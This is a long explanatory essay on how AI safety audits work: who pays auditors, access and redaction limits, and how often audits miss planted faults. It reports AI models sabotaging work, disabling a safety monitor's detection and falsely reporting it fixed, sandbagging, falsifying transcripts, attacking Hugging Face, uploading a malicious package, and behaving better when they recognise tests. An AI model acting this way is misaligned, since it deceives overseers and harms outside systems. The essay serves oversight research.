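Safety engineers disagree about how well AI companies use safety cases. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers there start writing one when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly proposed writing one after training, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that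 passing the final tests is only part of the argument. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work in general. They note that most practitioners think safety cases work, while critics say they create false assurance. A hostile reviewer reduces that danger only if the decision-maker reads the review.

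### When readers take a finding for an approval

The main objection is that readers will treat a reassuring finding as an approval despite the footnote. A hospital manager can't judge whether METR was right to rely on the trend, so they will look for a one-sentence answer, and "we do not believe it meets the Critical threshold" sounds like a clearance. Some people had already mistaken METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude for audits, and METR had to correct them. Brundage and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from readers' inability to judge the evidence themselves, and want auditors to publish "trustworthy conclusions that outsiders can rely on".

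The press coverage of Sol gives defenders of the reporting model a partial reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and reported that the performance figures were barely usable. Transformer did much the same. But these are specialist publications, and record levels of cheating are unusually newsworthy. Their coverage is weak evidence of how a board or a corporate buyer would read a report with less striking findings and the same reassuring sentence.

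A detailed report gives readers reasoning they can dispute. Transformer could challenge METR's reassurance because METR had explained its reasoning, which a bare certificate would not have done. But when most of the key evidence stays secret, readers are not much better off with a report than with a certificate. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae notes that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

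The objection also says that someone must still decide. Defenders of report-only audits agree, and want that person to be identifiable. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, the owner has to reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. An auditor can tell the owner how large the risk seems to be, but has no special authority to accept it on behalf of the people who would bear it.

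Developers mostly act as risk owners. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would slow or stop the development or deployment of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, which leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient. Anthropic faced a similar judgement after METR's November assessment. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

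METR had done what an outside body would do under this position, and the decision remained with Anthropic, which had written the threshold and would bear much of the commercial cost of admitting to having crossed it. Anyone who thinks that is too much to ask of a company has a reason to give the decision to a public authority, but a weaker reason to give it to an auditor, who would face the same uncertain evidence and might depend on Anthropic for the next contract.

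## The case that audits on the developer's terms mislead

Critics of the current arrangements doubt that the published report reflects what the auditor found, which both positions so far assume. If a developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee, sets the questions and can strike out passages, it can use any of these powers to keep bad news out of the report without bribing anyone or lying.

A developer can hire a lenient firm that hopes for next year's contract, leave the riskiest version of the model out of the scope, and cut a paragraph from the report because the evidence is confidential. Even if every auditor were honest, the published reports would still be too favourable, because the auditors who would have written harsher ones did not get the contracts.

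In the earlier example, an informed observer thought a concealed fault 30 percent likely, and an audit would find it half the time. A clean report lowered the probability to about 18 percent. If the developer's influence keeps half of the bad findings out of print, readers get a clean report in three-quarters of the cases where the fault exists, and the probability falls only to about 24 percent (0.225 / (0.225 + 0.70)). The report then justifies less than half the reassurance it seems to give, and readers could not tell this from its text.

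The same reasoning makes an unfavourable report more believable, because it appeared even though the developer had both a motive and a chance to stop it.

Critics call the misuse of clean audit reports "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu (2022) argue in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that without agreed standards on who audits, what they examine and how, an audit can give false assurance and provide cover for harmful or illegal practices. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, became a standard example in 2021, when it publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it covered one narrow use and left out the features that had drawn most criticism, such as the analysis of applicants' faces. On his account, the public would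 have been misinformed even if the auditor was right about everything it examined.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Indian factories. Many polluting plants in the state of Gujarat had to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid a private auditor approved by the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

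Under the new rules, auditors were randomly assigned to plants rather than chosen by them, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat fee. Independent technical teams later repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

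The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This is a modest effect, equivalent to moving a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. But nobody had changed the pollution limits or given the plants new equipment, so more truthful auditing was enough to reduce emissions.

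Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the problem in Gujarat wasn't simply some bad auditors. All of these auditors already had the regulator's approval, which is a reason to doubt that accreditation can be the main safeguard for AI audits.

Duflo and colleagues introduced central payment, random assignment and the threat of a second measurement together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. This is a serious gap for AI because pooled funding, the reform people propose most often, might achieve little if the auditor never expects anyone to check its work.

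A second team can measure the dust in a chimney and get nearly the same number as the first, but nobody can yet measure a model's tendency to deceive that consistently. The Gujarat auditors could find the right number and often reported a different one, whereas an AI auditor who reports no sign of deception may sincerely not know whether the model deceives. Changing who pays auditors would make them more honest but no better at finding faults.

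Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had them, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they specialise in different risks. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could penalise them or shut them down, so they had a reason to clean up once the readings were accurate. A developer that volunteers for an audit under the White House Accord faces no comparable threat.

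The finding about incentives carries over best to AI audits. Auditors misreported a number that a second team could easily have checked, so the same pressures probably affect AI auditors, who make many more judgements that nobody can check.

### What to pay an auditor for

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a public fund that paid AI auditors for each fault they caught could destroy the market for good audits.

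The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The companies race to bring a new capability to market, and one that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good detection tools. Without government support, auditors who invest lose money, while the rest break even and catch nothing. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave, but the government can't see this. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most.

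The most interesting case is when companies behave safely only if they face a good auditor. Suppose, with invented figures, that good tools cost an auditor $1 million and the government pays auditors $3 million for each unsafe company they catch. Auditors invest in the tools, and the companies notice and start behaving safely. The auditors who invested then catch no one and lose $1 million each, while those who didn't invest lose nothing, so auditors stop investing and the companies go back to behaving unsafely. Bova and colleagues call payments of this kind "Adversarial Incentives".

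Under a proposal called "Vigilant Incentives", auditors are paid by default and go unpaid only if the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is $3 million and good tools cost $1 million, a good auditor of a safe company keeps $2 million. A poor auditor of an unsafe company keeps the full $3 million unless the government discovers the miss. If the government discovers a share *q* of misses, the poor auditor earns $3(1 − *q*) million on average, so investing in good tools pays only if 2 > 3(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is more than one-third.

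So the proposal works only if someone can find out what auditors missed. Bova and colleagues say governments would need strong capacity to monitor the market themselves. In Gujarat, repeated measurements revealed what auditors had missed. Without some equivalent, the scheme pays good and bad auditors the same.

The model has other limits. The incentives did less good when it included only about ten AI companies, and the frontier has fewer than that. Rewarding auditors can also slow companies down when the risks are low, which the paper calls overregulation. And because the model matches companies with auditors, it leaves out the critics' main worry, that a client will switch to a more lenient auditor. The model is most useful as a warning about bounties. A very good auditor may catch little because its clients know they would be caught, so the number of catches can be a misleading measure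 of how well an auditor does its job.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

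Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It said the work was too urgent to wait for such funding. Until such funding is available, it plans to try different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models, and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

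The fee may matter less than the other business between the two companies. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's model, Claude. They have also launched a cybersecurity product together, which Accenture markets as Cyber.AI. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude deceived its users, they would be reporting a problem with a product that their colleagues sell, a conflict similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron.

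Accenture's size gives it some protection, because it has many other clients and would survive losing one evaluation contract, which a small testing company might not. It had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a reason to go easy on both companies.

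On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, they said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings.

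Accenture seems plainly to fail the condition about other business. The signatories ask for less on fees than one might expect. Their minimum would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but not a flat fee from the developer. Yet even a flat fee can depend on the findings in practice if the developer decides each year whether to renew the contract. A stricter letter would have covered who chooses the evaluator and who can dismiss it.

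### METR takes no fee but needs access

METR, the nonprofit that tested Sol, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks and other critics have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Both claims can be true, since an auditor can refuse a company's money and still have friends there or share donors with its investors. Such ties are a reason to want a second auditor with different ones, but they are not evidence that METR has changed a finding. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was speeding up its own research considerably, a finding that did not favour the company.

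METR itself has provided better evidence of a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated part of the incident and published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

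In a footnote, the investigators wrote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They added that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions within their scope.

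Both statements can be true, because a writer can keep every conclusion and still soften an adjective, agree to a cut that wasn't strictly necessary, or move the worst example further down. The reader learns that something of this kind happened, but not where. The investigators deserve credit for saying so, since most auditors under the same pressure would probably keep quiet.

Their motive was partly public-spirited, because they wanted other investigations to happen, but the effect on the text is the same as if they had been protecting their own future access. Central payment would not have helped, because no fee was involved. As long as a developer can decide whether to let auditors in, all auditors have to consider whether they will be let in again. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove that pressure, and even under the Illinois law the developer hires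 the auditor.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the public report except Wijk and colleagues' general description of the scope and terms of their work. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. They told readers at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

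Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the investigation for being short and for relying on AI agents to read the evidence. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The visits totalled six days, but OpenAI had planned only two days and invited the investigators back twice, once to answer their questions about the data and once to provide fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

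The auditors also published very unflattering findings. Roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, and agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts. A developer with complete control over its auditors would not have let this out, at least not in such detail, so these findings deserve a good deal of trust. Readers should be slower to conclude that something is absent because the report does not mention it.

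### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with access close to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months, six people | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
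| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Not announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

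The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of the four assessors but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. They stay for short periods, cannot read the company's Slack messages, and can talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main point of having evaluators inside a company. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team.

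Goodfire's work is hard to call an audit. It will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and although it will also publish some findings, Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. There is nothing wrong with hiring specialists to improve a product, but customers who hear that OpenAI has "four independent assessors" may wrongly count Goodfire as one of four checks on the company.

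Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and they show how much the wording of a contract can matter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These details come from a statement by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

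According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may similarly withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to OpenAI's intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may make suggestions.

The promise not to hide bad news is worth having but hard to enforce. Almost anything inside an AI company can count as intellectual property, and a damaging training record is likely to be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. An outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell whether the company was protecting intellectual property or avoiding embarrassment.

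Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has some merit, because an engineer may be wrong about what another team does and an attestation puts the company on record. But it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from its employees. If an engineer says that a manager ignored warnings about a model, but no document records the warnings and OpenAI declines to attest to them, Apollo can't tell readers about them. It can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

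Staff may also be reluctant to speak. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he expects them to make others more cautious. All three have criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all after Altman's pledge. The three have reason to be angry with the company, but they also know how it works internally better than most critics do.

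By 4 December, researchers at a group called Nightingale were warning that the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would be a respectable result if readers understood it as inconclusive, but the critics fear that people will instead remember that Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI and found nothing.

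Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller task, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Transluce intends to report to the public as well as to OpenAI. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so readers will learn least about the models that no outside customer has tried. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results influence releases. The METR agreement may also grow, since a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is "pending mutual agreement" on its scope. The assessors therefore begin their first reports while still negotiating the next round of access, the position METR described in its footnote.

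### Secrets and reputations

Developers have real reasons for wanting some control over audits. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and evaluators work for several competing companies. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers worry evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a full account of how to evade a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it, at least until the developer repaired it.

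These reasons justify some controls much better than others. In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, METR and Redwood researchers used company-issued devices that never left the premises. This protects secrets whether the findings are good or bad. But the evaluators also agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and not to disclose the redactions independently. The last restriction is much harder to defend. A statement that "OpenAI removed evidence relevant to our second conclusion" would rarely give a competitor anything useful, and it would help the public judge how much to trust the conclusion. Apollo's November contract allows such statements, which makes it better in this respect than the summer terms.

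Auditors can avoid all of these terms by testing public products without the developer's cooperation, but they then see much less, and the developer still has some power over them. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers complained that company rules against misuse were deterring legitimate safety testing, because testers feared losing their accounts or being sued or prosecuted. They asked for a "safe harbor" to protect responsible audits, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. With that protection, an outside auditor could publish whatever it found in a public product, but it still could not examine an internal model or read a training log.

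For now, the auditors with the deepest access are therefore the ones who most need the developer's goodwill. What METR and Redwood published about the Hugging Face attack suggests that such auditors' reports can still be useful, though some critics conclude that they are worthless. If an auditor working on these terms reports a fault, the fault is probably real. But to judge a report that finds no fault, readers need to know what the auditor was allowed to see and what the developer took out. If the auditor may not tell them, that report should count for very little.

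## How often auditors miss faults

An auditor with full access and freedom to publish can still miss a fault. The value of a clean report from such an auditor depends mainly on the detection rate, the share of the faults present that an audit finds.

Suppose an informed observer thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault, and the audit raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. If the audit detects 70 percent of faults, it clears 30 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so 3.4 percent of the 885 cleared models are faulty. If it detects only 30 percent of faults, it clears 70 faulty models, and 7.6 percent of the cleared models are faulty.

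| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.6 percent | 40 percent |
| 70 percent | 3.4 percent | 61 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.2 percent | 67 percent |

An audit that detects 5 percent of faults is useless here, because it flags faulty and sound models equally often. If the audit detects 30 percent, a clean report lowers the observer's estimate of the chance of a fault by about a quarter, and at 70 percent by about two-thirds. For a clean report to lower that estimate to 1 percent, the audit would have to detect about 91 percent of faults. All of these audits could produce reports with the same wording.

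False alarms hardly affect the value of a clean report. If the audit that detects 70 percent of faults raised false alarms on 10 percent of sound models instead of 5 percent, the chance of a fault after a clean report would rise only from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. But the chance of a fault after an alarm would fall from 61 to 44 percent, making the finding much easier for a developer to dismiss.

### Planting a fault to see who finds it

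Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so ordinary audits can't show what share of faults auditors catch. Researchers instead use a hidden-fault test, which they usually call an auditing game. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the method in 2025. They trained a small Claude model to pursue a hidden objective connected with reward hacking, and worked hard to make it difficult to discover. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. All four teams examined the same model, so the 75 percent success rate is evidence about how much teams differ, but almost no evidence about how they would do on another fault.

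People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. So Anthropic built AI agents to do the searching and ran them many times on the same model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. This is less than one might hope, since just four independent attempts at 13 percent each would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time. Pooling also requires someone to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

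A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to review many suspicious transcripts. The researchers told a third agent which behaviour to look for, and it built a test that correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. Checking whether a model flatters its users is much easier than finding out what is wrong with it, so an audit against a specific criterion will usually be more reliable than an open-ended search.

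Most of the people and agents searching for faults in these tests work for the developer. The results therefore don't directly measure outside auditors, who use similar methods but usually have less access and time.

### Saboteurs that don't hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the checks Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal it. They also included two harmless models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who helps run Anthropic's real checks had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

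He got all five right and was more than 97 percent sure about the saboteurs. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had scored the incriminating transcripts correctly as individual items, but the summary left them out, and the average scores hid them among thousands of transcripts with milder oddities. Anyone who had read only the summary would have cleared the other two saboteurs. A board or customer who sees only an audit's summary could make the same mistake, even when the auditor has the evidence.

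Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but an auditor who catches such saboteurs only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight. Treutlein and colleagues say that harder tests should use subtler sabotage and models that hide it.

### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder test on sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities. Developers choose safeguards partly based on how a model performs in tests, so they could release a sandbagging model with too little protection.

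In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they scored below their true ability on some tests, and the other three performed honestly. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the search. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are statistical tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. UK AISI counts ten detection methods across the study, but the researchers tried some of them only after the game, when they knew the answers.

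The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. A coin toss for each model would have averaged two and a half correct.

In the example at the start of this section, the audit raised a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. The blue team's first attempt raised one on every sound model. An auditor who flags every model has a detection rate of 100 percent but doesn't help anyone distinguish faulty models from sound ones, so a detection rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is published with it.

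One method that did help was training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much for a safety decision, because an auditor can measure how dangerous the model is with its ability restored without settling whether it was hiding that ability. But the auditor needs permission to train the model, and the red team's sandbaggers may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms without being made to.

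The red team's models may also have been harder to catch than a model that began sandbagging on its own. The red team trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, where the blue team might have read it. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

### The same auditor on 56 models

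Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 different behaviours into copies of one openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess. They made one copy for each combination, which gave 56 models.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it could make ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. This rule is generous, since a board would have little use for an audit that reported ten possible faults when nine were imaginary.

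The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second AI to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Success also depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 faults. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which type most resembles a frontier model with a real fault.

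Plain chat exposed one planted behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did so in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look. Without that tool, an auditor would probably have cleared the model.

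The investigator also missed faults when it had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely reproduced the expected test answers. A tool showed internal activity related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Too much evidence could also lower its success rate. When the investigator started with summaries of conversations that another agent had collected, the rate fell to 30.9 percent, partly because it explored less on its own.

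Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average detection rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent because models admitted to faults they didn't have. Anthropic, though, had found that tools for reading a model's internals and searching its training data were the key to its earlier game. The AuditBench investigator could not search training data, which may explain part of the difference. Deeper access doesn't automatically raise the detection rate, since the auditor also has to know how to use it.

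Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 as their investigator. It was a small model even then, and a stronger one may do better now. The models that auditors must examine have also improved. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often auditors would report a fault in a model without one.

### The planted fault that Anthropic missed

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model reports that in the company's latest hidden-fault test, its alignment audit "did not detect" a model trained to put bugs into code only after people had used it over several linked sessions. Researchers had not trained the model to deny doing this.

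This result can be read as fairly reassuring. The researchers chose the behaviour because it was hard for an audit to find, so one failure is poor evidence of how audits perform on average. Anthropic had already said that its audits might miss behaviour that rarely occurs in the situations they cover, and it has other defences for such cases. Its monitoring of real use detected the harmful behaviour, and its checks on training data picked up the data that caused it. Anthropic also says the fault would have done no harm in the way its staff were then using models, though a new tool could have changed that.

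A more worrying interpretation is that the fault was not especially unusual. Anthropic considers the conditions that triggered it plausible in real use, and the model did not conceal it. The developer's other defences do not protect a hospital that uses the model in its own software and relies on the audit alone.

Earlier exercises don't settle how often auditors miss faults. Anthropic says its audits caught the misaligned models in all of them, but its list includes the exercise in which an agent found only 7 of 10 behaviours. One of the three it missed was a model quietly doing poor research, which Anthropic counts as relevant to the risks it was assessing. In another exercise, reviewers found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but they also found milder problems in all four comparison models. The original game with human teams was the only exercise in which Anthropic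 had worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover.

Most of the successes therefore came from easier tests, and the most recent failure came from a hard one. The exercises don't show that Anthropic's audits usually fail. But they can't support a claim that auditors detect a high proportion of faults that are subtle or depend on unusual circumstances, which are the faults people most need an expert's opinion on.

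METR had raised a related doubt a month earlier, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. But it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a model.

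### A fault that nobody had planted

By September 2026 Anthropic had found four previously missed incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

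Anthropic concluded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same traits, which Anthropic calls recklessness and biased reasoning, so the audits had found the right fault but underestimated its severity. A count of faults found and missed would not capture this kind of error, although a fault's severity may decide whether a company releases the model.

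Anthropic says the behaviour went unnoticed because the company had never tested with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The behaviour was common in that situation, so a few runs of the new exercise would have revealed what ten thousand more runs of the old tests might have missed.

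Anthropic's first search for past incidents, in which AI agents scanned about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation helped to uncover it before the investigators had begun work. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

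### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would in use. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then, auditors catch a smaller share of its faults.

If a fault shows up in one out of every hundred realistic situations, 300 attempts give the auditor a 95 percent chance of seeing it, as with the filter in the first section. If the model recognises 90 percent of these situations as tests and behaves well in them, only 30 attempts can still reveal the fault, and the chance of seeing it drops to 26 percent. If the model recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many similar tests the auditor adds. In each case the auditor may get 300 clean results and no sign that anything is wrong.

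The model needn't be plotting anything. It is enough that training has left it more careful in situations that look like examinations.

Tests of ability suffer less from this problem. If a model writes working attack code in a test, it can write attack code, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A test of alignment has to establish what the model will do when nobody is testing it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls such evaluations "still nascent". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether four frontier models sabotaged safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. They also examined whether the models could distinguish the tests from real use. Reporting this alongside a clean result makes the result much easier to interpret.

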